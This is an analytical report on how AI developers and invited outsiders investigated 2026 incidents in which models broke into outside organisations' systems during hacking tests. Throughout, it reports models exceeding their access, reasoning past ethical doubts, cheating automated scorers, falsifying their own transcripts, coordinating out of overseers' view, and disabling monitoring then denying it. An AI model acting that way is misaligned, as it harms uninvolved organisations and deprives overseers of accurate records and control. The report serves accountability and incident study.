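# Independence and credibility when AI developers investigate their own failures

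## What an incident inquiry does and what makes one independent

An incident inquiry is a structured effort, after a harmful or alarming event, to establish what happened, why it happened and what should change. Aviation and the armed forces have long conducted such inquiries, but AI developers have little experience with them. Developers are also in an awkward position, because when an AI system does damage, the company that built it usually holds the evidence, decides what anyone examines and writes the public account.

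Four developers were in that position in the summer of 2026, after their models broke into outside organisations' computer systems during tests of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The two that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed nothing. In *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, Meta confirmed to Osmonbekov (2026) that it had had a similar case. Google confirmed that its Gemini models had entered three companies' servers, but only after a newspaper had run the story, according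 to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026). The logs of what the models did were held by the developers or by Irregular, the security firm involved in the Anthropic, Meta and Google tests. Anyone else had to start by asking one of these companies to find out how serious the incidents were.

### Four purposes that get in each other's way

People want four things from an inquiry. They want the facts, including which commands the AI system ran and whose data it took. They want the causes, such as why a supposedly sealed test machine had a live internet connection. Some want blame, meaning a finding about who must pay or resign. People also want reform, so that the same thing does not happen again.

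Assigning blame interferes with the other three. An engineer who left a connection open will tell much more to a colleague who wants to fix the process than to someone whose notes may end up with a prosecutor. A lawyer who expects a claimant to quote the report in court will strike out the sentence admitting that somebody should have checked, which is the sentence other developers most need to read.

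In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) compared incident reporting in nine industries, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare. They found that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare in practice because the two goals often call for opposite designs. People stop reporting voluntarily to an agency that can fine them. Wei and Heim suggest that pursuing both goals may require separate systems. An inquiry that can compel testimony depends less on goodwill than voluntary reporting does, but it still needs some, since a reluctant witness can answer only the exact question asked.

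Software engineers use the "blameless postmortem", a review that describes a failure without looking for a person to punish. Anthropic cited this practice in its July disclosure and said it would approach the fixes as if all the responsibility were its own. The blameless approach mostly protected its testing partner. But the practice developed among colleagues, and it is an odd fit when an organisation declares an examination of itself blameless, as Anthropic did here without the involvement of the companies whose systems the models entered.

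Publishing the facts quickly also leaves less time to work out the causes. Anthropic published a week after its search began, which was good for the people who needed to know. It later wrote that the hurry had limited its analysis, and it withdrew part of its explanation of why the models had acted as they did.

### Who runs the inquiry

The simplest arrangement is a self-investigation, run by the staff of the organisation whose system or conduct is in question. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all began this way, and Meta promised a "full retrospective" once it had the facts. Staff can start the same day and already know the systems. An inquiry that uses outside advisers is still a self-investigation if the company runs it and writes the report. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings,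 but the investigation and the report remained OpenAI's.

Public bodies investigate themselves too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. Developers usually disclose such incidents, but here the institute did. It was still partly reporting on its own conduct, because it ran the test and the model had internet access by design.

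In a commissioned inquiry, the organisation under examination chooses outsiders and admits them on agreed terms, whether or not it pays them. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, sent three people to OpenAI's offices for six days to study the Hugging Face attack, and METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The inquiry was still commissioned, because OpenAI had invited the investigators.

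A regulator investigating an incident can punish, and it usually has legal powers that an invited investigator lacks. It also has a stake in the findings, since its own rules or inattention may be among the causes.

An independent board avoids that conflict. It is a standing public body that investigates under its own legal authority and neither regulates nor operates what it investigates. The usual model is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can publicly criticise the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In September 2026, the board rejected the FAA's responses to 11 of the 33 recommendations it had made after a mid-air collision that killed 67 people (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*).

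### The six controls

These labels are a rough guide at best, because a generous company can give invited outsiders more freedom than a timid regulator gives its own inspectors. Asking who holds each of six controls over the inquiry is more informative. Each control has a simple yes-or-no test, and a "yes" means that the company under examination does not hold it.

| Control | Test |
|---|---|
| Start | Could the inquiry have begun if the company had wanted none? |
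| Scope | Could the investigators have examined a week the company preferred to leave out? |
| Appointment and funding | Would the investigators have kept their place and their money after asking an unwelcome question? |
| Access to evidence | Could they have obtained a record that nobody at the company had picked out for them? |
| Publication | Could an embarrassing finding have reached the public in the investigators' own words? |
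| Follow-up | Will someone outside the company check whether the promised changes happened? |

A company can hand over some of these and keep the rest, so a reader learns little from the word "independent" alone. METR (2025) is an example from before the break-ins. METR reviewed the methods behind OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI was about to release. The experiments were meant to show whether a malicious user could retrain the model to be dangerous. METR had real influence and sent OpenAI 17 recommendations. But OpenAI's guidelines determined which recommendations were in scope, and a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its public write-up to OpenAI for review and approval. To its credit, METR disclosed this requirement at the top of the write-up; readers would not have known about it otherwise.

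Such terms are common. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes outside assessment of AI companies as relying on one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, under which developers can substantially influence its timing, scope and publication.

An inquiry's lack of independence is hardest for outsiders to notice when the developer decides whether the inquiry starts. Google learned of the May break-ins at the end of July and judged that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). If no newspaper had found out, nobody outside Google would have argued about the scope of an inquiry or the cuts to its report.

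Publication is less clear-cut, because a company often has reasonable grounds for a redaction right, the right to remove material from a report before it is released. A report on a break-in may contain victims' names, a working method of attack, or trade secrets. It may also contain material that is merely embarrassing, and outside readers can't tell from a redaction which kind was removed.

### Being right and being believed

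Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. An honest internal report can accurately describe what happened but still lack credibility, meaning that readers who cannot see the evidence have no good reason to think the report is accurate.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the gap. Suppose that before any report appears, a reader thinks an incident is equally likely to have been minor or serious. If it was minor, the investigators will report it as minor. If it was serious, they will still report it as minor with probability q, because they missed the worst part or somebody took it out. After reading a report of "minor", the reader should put the probability that the incident really was minor at 1/(1 + q). That is 91% if q is 0.1, but 56% if q is 0.8, only slightly above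 the 50% the reader started with. The report may have the same wording in both cases and be true in both. Taking the six controls away from the company is a way to lower q and to let the reader see that it has been lowered.

Admissions are easier to believe than reassurances for the same reason. Some weeks after its first disclosure, Anthropic wrote that it had missed an incident and had been too ready to accept its models' own account of what they believed. Readers had little reason to doubt this, since a company gains nothing by inventing such failures. Its statement that a much wider search had found no other case as severe may be equally true, but outsiders had only the company's word for it. Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate.

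Publishing more about incidents would help, up to a point. The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* notes that details of Meta's incident are scarce and that Anthropic did not reveal which websites its models had breached. Anthropic said it held back most of the logs to protect the organisations affected, which is a reasonable motive. Brundage and colleagues note that many of the details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. Someone therefore has to examine them on the public's behalf, and the public has to decide whether to trust that person.

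### Independence is not skill, access or honesty

Structural independence comes from rules about who controls an inquiry. It is separate from expertise, access and personal honesty, and an inquiry can easily have some of these without the others. Suppose a scheduling agent made by a company called Larkfield wipes a hospital's appointment records. Parliament appoints a panel of retired judges with its own budget and the right to publish whatever it likes. None of the judges knows how to read an agent's logs, and Larkfield sends them only a forty-page summary. Larkfield also invites in three researchers who know such systems well. It shows them every log from the week of the accident, but keeps the right to choose which week they see and to cut material from their report.

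The researchers will probably give the better account of that week. But if the agent had been deleting records on a smaller scale for a month beforehand, they could describe everything they saw honestly and still miss it. The judges are free to ask about the earlier month but may not know that they should. A hospital deciding whether to switch the agent back on would want both groups to work together.

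Even honest investigators also work under pressure when an inquiry's structure is weak. METR disclosed that while its staff were drafting the Hugging Face report and negotiating cuts to it, they were conscious that a harsh experience might deter developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some judgment calls. METR stands by its conclusions. Such admissions are rare, and this one is some evidence of the investigators' integrity, but investigators who needed no invitation would not have had that particular worry.

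### Transcripts and the trouble with AI evidence

Most AI incident inquiries rely on transcripts. An AI agent works in a loop in which the model writes out some reasoning (its "chain of thought"), issues a command to a computer, receives the result, and reasons again. The software around the model saves these steps in order as a transcript. The commands and results show what the agent did, with some exceptions described below. The reasoning is the model's account of why, but Anthropic cautions that models do not always write down everything that bears on what they do. Anthropic's first explanation of its incidents went wrong by treating the models' repeated statements that they were in a simulation as what they believed.

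An AI incident can leave more transcripts than anyone can read, unlike an air crash, where any trained investigator can examine the wreckage. METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which models process text), plus more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents under investigation had sent one another. They used AI agents for most of the reading. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they produced over a thousand pages of analysis that was itself hard to check. The model doing the reading, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told Axios in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that the team did not think the model had deceived them but had no way to confirm this.

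Anthropic's wider search covered about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At that scale, an inquiry can find only the transcripts its search terms pick up. Anthropic's earlier, smaller search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed a set of relevant ones.

The evidence is also easy to alter, and unlike in a plane crash, the thing under investigation may have tampered with it. METR estimates that over 7% of the transcripts it studied contained entries the agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot, though it could not rule out falsifications that were harder to detect. Many other transcripts had gaps, often because the agent's working environment had reset itself. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted and METR noticed no sign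 otherwise, but careful edits by people can go unnoticed.

Even a complete transcript can confuse a newcomer. During their first two visits, the METR and Redwood team thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the agents' messages, meant a stage of a large project. On the third visit they learned it was an agent's name. They also needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had assembled the data, and spoke with nine of them in some depth.

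Investigators can rerun an AI incident in a way they can't rerun a plane crash. If they have the model, they can restart it from a chosen moment in the transcript, change what it sees, and see whether it acts differently. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5, the model whose misbehaviour worried it most, and found that stronger hints that the outside world was real barely changed the model's behaviour; only unambiguous proof made it stop. But this method requires access to the model, which belongs to the developer. METR could not query the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had deactivated and made inaccessible even to its own researchers.

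Victims keep their own records. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access on July 13, and METR's reading of the transcripts supports that date. Such records can reveal errors in a developer's account of when an intruder arrived or what it touched. But they contain nothing about the agent's instructions or reasoning, and a victim that never noticed the break-in may not know to check them.

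## What developers find when they investigate themselves

A developer that investigates its own failure already has the transcripts, the model and the people who set up the test. This access helped Anthropic work quickly in July 2026. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching its old evaluation runs and halted all its hacking tests. It had found three incidents by the next day, began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its findings on 30 July.

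Once Anthropic started looking, it moved quickly, probably faster than an outside body could have. But it started looking only after a rival had admitted to something similar, and the oldest of the three incidents dated from April.

### Anthropic's two accounts

All three incidents happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company, then identified it as real and stopped.

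In July, Anthropic judged this to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model's conduct departs from what its developers intend. It argued that the models had some reason to mistake the real internet for a replica, since the prompt had ruled the real one out. The oldest of the three models had kept attacking after recognising a real target, while the newest had stopped. Anthropic saw this as a hopeful sign that more advanced models may behave better, but said it would need more tests to be confident.

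A careful reader could have doubted the label even then, because Anthropic quoted Mythos 5's written reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay" and conceded that the lengths the model went to were not ideal behaviour.

In August, while Anthropic's staff were assembling transcripts for METR, they found the runs that the July search, which relied on AI agents, had missed. One of these runs contained a fourth incident. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its practice target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but a second configuration mistake had disabled the command for quitting. It then broke into a stranger's machine and read one person's private information. Anthropic did not learn of this for about seven months.

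Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. The new search found the four known incidents again and nothing else that Anthropic rated, on its own scale, as similarly severe or worse. Finding all four is weak evidence that the search worked, because a search that catches only 80% of serious incidents would still find all four about 41% of the time, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it ran the search. The search also began by looking for signs of internet access, so it would tend to miss harm that an agent did inside a closed network.

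On 9 September, Anthropic published the reassessment that withdrew its July explanation, which had accepted the models' own statements as true. The company now called the models' behaviour misaligned. It identified recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task, and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

### Experiments that need the model

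Anthropic changed its mind because of experiments that outsiders could not have run without its help. In the simplest one, it showed each piece of evidence that Mythos 5 had met during the incident to a fresh copy of the model, without the surrounding story. The fresh copies classified 79% of these items as signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5's reasoning clearly treated incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. So the model could tell the difference, but something about being in the middle of the task kept it from doing so.

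The most telling experiment restarted Mythos 5 with stronger hints that its target was real. Just before committing to publish the package, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of reruns without the hints and 88% with them, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns either way. This is hard to reconcile with the July account, because if a false belief had been driving the behaviour, changing the belief should have changed the behaviour. Even after unambiguous proof made it abandon its original route, the model looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of reruns.

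Researchers also inserted a reminder of which systems the exercise covered. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. Anthropic suspects that a model tends to keep doing whatever it has just been doing.

Opus 4.7 failed differently, because it assumed it had permission to access the company's systems and almost never checked. It had recognised the company as real all along, and further proof made almost no difference. It kept engaging the company's systems in 67% of reruns with the proof and 69% without it. A notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and a blunter note from the operator cut it to zero. The two incidents look much alike from outside, and an investigator who saw only the commands and their results would probably have proposed the same remedy for both.

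The reruns also cast doubt on July's most reassuring finding, that the newest model had stopped by itself. When Anthropic restarted that model at the point where it had recognised a real company, the model stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of reruns. Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been luck. The model might have stopped later in the other reruns, but Anthropic is unsure how likely that was.

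Anthropic also looked at the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. One tool turns these numbers into a paragraph of ordinary language. Mythos 5 referred to its surroundings as simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them the tool's paragraph suggested the surroundings were real, although the model had not written this. The model may have had doubts it did not write down, but the tool can produce false statements, and Anthropic treats the result as weak support at best. Anthropic trusts the written reasoning and models' answers to questions more, even though those answers change with the wording. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm about twice as often when researchers said the question was private and no operator would read the answer.

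These methods have some weaknesses. A rerun often starts from a transcript in which the model has already misbehaved, so it may exaggerate how likely the behaviour is. Anthropic used AI models to classify most of the results and could not check them all by hand. It says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant, but it published a single assessment.

### Looking for a cause in training

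Only the developer can search a model's training for the causes of its behavior. Anthropic did this and found no single root cause. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in about 2% to 3% of training episodes, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training was not directly rewarding them. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. It was right that they were simulated, since most training takes place in mock-ups. Anthropic thinks this may have made its models more likely to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure.

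The search did turn up a decision that Anthropic now calls a mistake, which was to leave a few exercises out of the training of Mythos 5. The company had trained one version with these exercises, which teach a model to accept failure when a task is impossible, and one without them. Anthropic suspected that the exercises made the model lazy, and its employees found the version without them much more usable. The company released that version, although it had scored slightly worse on alignment tests. In a later experiment, a branch of the model trained with a wider set of such exercises had a median score of 2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4 for the released model.

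This is probably the inquiry's most valuable finding and the one an outsider would have been least likely to reach, because an investigator would have had to know that a second version existed before asking for it. The admission is also believable, because Anthropic acknowledges that it weighed usability against alignment and got the balance wrong.

Comparisons that flatter current products call for more caution. Under the heading "Newer models improve on Claude Mythos 5", Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of simulated exercises, against 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. But the older Opus 4.7, one of the models behind the incidents, did so in only 22%. The newer models do look better than Opus 4.7 on a separate test of breaking out of a closed environment, at 15% and 0% against 48%. Anthropic published all of these numbers and warned against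 ranking the models too finely, but it chose the worst performer as the comparison for its heading.

Anthropic also had to correct the September account a day after publication, because it was wrong about how long the malicious package had stayed online and how many systems the research model had entered. The July account had been more accurate on both.

### OpenAI's missed warnings

OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August. It covers the agents' movements, the weaknesses in OpenAI's research network, the training that shaped the models and the changes the company planned. It is also the main public source on how often OpenAI's staff and monitoring tools had detected signs of trouble beforehand.

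| Date (2026) | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents leaving each other messages on a shared server and reaching the internet without permission | The report mentions no response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After the server failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
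| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and the next day connected its agents to the attack |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI recognised the attack a week after it ended, and needed Hugging Face's help to do so. The credentials that OpenAI's responders had found matched the ones that Hugging Face knew an attacker had taken, and Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

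In a later statement reported in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had disclosed the attack "the very next day". That is true counting from 20 July, when the company understood what had happened, but disclosure came eight weeks after the first sighting in May. Counting from May is a little harsh on OpenAI, since what its staff saw then was a precursor and not the attack itself. But a company that writes its own timeline chooses which date to emphasise, and readers are likely to remember that one.

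OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the decision of 27 June, which no victim's records would have shown. But it does not explain why the on-call staff thought the test could continue, or why the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware in early July of the agents' message board, which responders had found a week earlier. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and says it is separately reviewing how it handles alignment incidents. The report gives a minute-by-minute record of what the agents did but leaves the human decisions for later, whereas an outside investigator with control over scope would probably have started with them.

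OpenAI could investigate training as deeply as Anthropic had. The agents' test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI found in its training records that some agents had earned rewards for cheating, and that cheating had become more common during the training runs behind the attack.

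Yet OpenAI describes the attack as an "outlier scenario" produced by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The setting may well have been rare, but the company's own records show that the habits behind the attack had been growing for some time. As with Anthropic's "operational failure" in July, the evidence in the report is more worrying than its summary phrase.

### Cases that OpenAI chose to publish

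OpenAI missed its early warnings partly because it did not think of misbehaving agents as incidents. In the statement carried by Engadget, it said it had historically treated misalignment largely as a research question, to write up in research publications. It treated a break-in at another company as a security matter, which went through the usual emergency process. The trouble with this division became clear around the start of September, when Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year and used it to cheat on tests. CTech, citing the Reuters report, says OpenAI officials had known for weeks and had not disclosed it. SiliconANGLE reports that the company had seen the episode as another instance of a kind of misalignment it had already documented. OpenAI also said that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting such cases.

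In mid-September, OpenAI published six cases and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A month later, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 incidents on the company's disclosure page. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later.

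Some of the failures that developers find are serious. In June an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission, after writing in its reasoning that this might not be ethical. OpenAI rated the case critical. In another June case, which the company found only in September, an agent spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that nobody had given it. In a case from 6 October, an AI model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports about what it had found. This matters for self-investigation in general because both OpenAI and Anthropic depend on AI models to review evidence that is too long for people to read.

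On 20 October OpenAI added two incidents from its own coding work, described in ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent turned off automatic alerts to the security team. Another removed a monitoring tool from a program and then told its user that it had not. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguard, then read a routine instruction as permission to weaken it. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no "satisfying explanation" and would investigate further.

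OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a case it could not explain. A company managing its image would have waited for an explanation or supplied a comfortable one. The severity rating is harder to accept on trust. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), OpenAI did not place these two incidents among its most severe. That seems right if severity means damage done to outsiders. But OpenAI finds many of its other incidents through monitoring, so an agent that switches monitoring off can also keep the company from learning about other incidents. Someone else might have rated these two near the top of the scale for that reason.

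### Knowledge and self-interest

Critics tend to underestimate the case for self-investigation. Anthropic stopped its tests within hours of finding the first suspicious transcripts. It reran its models, looked at their activations and traced a training decision that outsiders could not have known about. Engineers who find a fault can also repair it without first persuading anyone else that it exists, and both companies announced extensive fixes within weeks.

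The drawback is that the same company picks the search terms, chooses the first public description and decides when to release it, and it has a large stake in all three decisions. Customers might leave. Victims might sue, and OpenAI's response team included outside lawyers. OpenAI was also preparing a large share offering in August 2026, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Even if nobody lies, a tired team with a deadline and two defensible descriptions will tend to pick the one that upsets fewer people.

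"Operational failure" was a convenient description because a firm can fix a configuration mistake quickly and share the responsibility with a testing partner, whereas misalignment is a defect in the product it sells. Both companies also tested whether their commercial products would have prevented the harm. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product could make attacks of this kind over 100 times less likely, and Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. Customers need to know this, but the companies also had a strong commercial interest in finding it out.

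Readers can be too suspicious of a developer's motives. Anthropic attributes its July mistake to haste, which is plausible because one of its automated monitors, which has no commercial interest, later made a similar mistake. When Anthropic tested the monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged about 1% of the model's actions with the model's written reasoning included and about half with the reasoning removed. Because of that reasoning, the monitor treated the actions as having no real consequences, as did the people who wrote the July account.

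Anthropic's correction supports both sides, because the company made two separate mistakes and discovered them in different ways. It found out by itself, with methods only it could use, that it had misread the models' motives. It then published a longer and less flattering explanation 41 days after the first, with the full Mythos 5 transcript. This counts against the claim that developers cannot be honest about their own failures.

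The gap in the search is better evidence for the sceptics. Anthropic's staff noticed the missing runs because they were preparing files for an outsider. They might have found them anyway, and there is no way to know. But Anthropic had finished the July search and published its results, and there is no sign that anyone planned to repeat the search. Anthropic also knew that METR would soon read the transcripts and judge the models' behaviour for itself, which is a good reason to correct the record first. For those 41 days, anyone who wanted to know how Claude had behaved had only the milder account, which listed three incidents instead of four.

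Readers can at least compare Anthropic's two accounts, but nobody can count the incidents that a company never finds or never mentions. The public cases do not help much in estimating that number, since they mostly show which companies publish. METR's catalogue of cases, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, has 24 entries from public documents: 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts do not show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. Companies shared another two cases with METR without their names attached.

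A developer that never searches its old transcripts finds nothing to add to such a list, so it looks safer than one that searches and publishes. This is a reason to be generous to companies that publish. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, usually a harsh critic, said that OpenAI had done "a good thing" when it described an earlier case in detail and paused internal use of the model while it built new safeguards. But praise is a weak incentive compared with the need to look safe before a share offering. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not have covered incidents like these. OpenAI can therefore stop adding to its list at any time.

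## Scope and access in the outside inquiry into OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

On 29 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI linked the attack on Hugging Face to its agents, it agreed to let a small outside team into its offices to examine the incident. Platformer described this step as voluntary. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, joined them under contract to METR. Their 91-page report came out on 26 August, at the same time as OpenAI's own.

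The inquiry is a good test of what invited outsiders can find out when the company keeps control of the scope. OpenAI gave the team more evidence as the team requested it, but the questions and dates did not change from what OpenAI had agreed to at the start.

### Seven questions

The agreement listed seven questions, which METR published in full. In shortened form, they were:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
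2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did separate copies of the models collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six resemble questions from a proposal that METR had published a day earlier. According to The Decoder, the proposal urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. But the agreement omits three of the proposal's topics, probably the ones most useful for preventing another incident. The team could not ask whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how the behaviour had arisen in training.

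OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each agent must break into a program through one particular weakness. The ExploitGym paper estimates that this is impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs. METR found that agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, which led them to each other and eventually to Hugging Face. This finding is useful to anyone who runs such tests. The question is also convenient for OpenAI, because it moves some of the responsibility to the test's design, while no question covered OpenAI's decision to run the test with weak barriers.

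The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, and the remedies it planned. METR could not check whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.

The inquiry's scope sometimes kept the investigators from pursuing a promising explanation. For example, they saw agents accept assignments from other agents as if these were instructions. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained the agents to collaborate with one another in certain cases, which could explain this behavior. Training was out of scope, so the team only recorded the remark.

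### The dates in scope

The inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI told the team that it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator control of the company's shared software server that day, and the end date because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. These dates are sensible for examining what happened to Hugging Face, but less suitable for examining why OpenAI did not prevent it, since OpenAI's staff had seen agents leaving each other messages a month before the start date.

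In practice the period was even shorter, because almost all the transcripts the team read came from 7 July or later. METR asked for one earlier transcript, from the agent believed to have first gained administrator control on 26 June, and OpenAI supplied it. That agent, too, had found a message board where other agents were helping one another. The messages no longer existed because OpenAI had wiped the server on 6 July while dealing with the security problem. OpenAI attested that the team was missing no critical steps from the days in between, but the team could not check this.

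The end date also meant that the investigators could not be sure the messages from the period they studied were unaltered. OpenAI copied the main message board on 20 July. By 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator permissions on the machines that ran it, which probably made it feasible for them to delete or edit old messages. The investigators had no transcripts from those last days, so they could not check whether this had happened. They thought tampering unlikely, because the agents they had seen trying to delete messages had failed and had little to gain from it.

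### Three visits and three pictures of the attack

The original plan was for two days on the premises. OpenAI invited the team back twice, and the evidence grew as follows.

| Visit | Evidence | What the team understood |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries at first, then about 200 more transcripts and, late on the last day, all 1.2 million entries | Too little for confident conclusions |
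| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts, with more time and computing capacity | The main kinds of message and much of the agents' reasoning, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had, making about 1,300 in all | The large collective projects, the agent that led many of them, and the falsified records |

OpenAI had compiled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. That is a reasonable way to reconstruct the intrusion itself, but it is likely to miss agents that had spent days on the message board doing other things, and their work turned out to explain the attack.

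The investigators suspected they were missing a lot. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for broader data, but said they were happy to carry on without it, provided they could describe the gap. OpenAI preferred that they carry on without it, because collecting everything would have taken substantial extra time.

During the second visit, the team found a way to estimate how much was missing from their transcripts. The message board was a separate record of the same events, so the investigators could take messages from it and look for the agents that had written them. They drew 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and found the agent responsible in their transcripts for only three of those 15. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with a more careful search and a larger sample, and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the attack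 activity.

To its credit, OpenAI did the larger check itself and invited the team back to see more. It used a much simpler rule to select the new transcripts, searching for every transcript from the two models involved, between 7 and 13 July, that mentioned the message board's address. A reader can understand this rule without knowing anything about OpenAI, and nobody at the company had to decide which transcripts were important. When the team repeated its test on the larger collection, it traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author. METR estimates that it ended up with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during that week.

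Getting the missing transcripts changed the investigators' account of the incident. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote afterwards that the team's understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" on the last visit. The investigators learned only then that agents had falsified parts of their own records, that one agent had organised much of the cheating, and how the various projects fitted together. They reached a decent understanding of many of these points on the final day.

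This matters most for the fifth question, about concealment. On an earlier visit, an AI-assisted search for deception had missed the falsified records. If OpenAI had decided that the outsiders had seen enough when it received the report on the second visit on 7 August, the published answer would have been honest and carefully qualified, but it would have left out the falsification, one of the most worrying things the agents did.

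### What the team found

The final report describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, although all were meant to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than looking for the answers to their tasks, and many helped with projects that did not raise their own scores.

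The agents generally recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, but none of them alerted anyone. The investigators saw plenty of reasoning about evading automated checks but little about deceiving people, though they warned that their searches could have missed rare cases.

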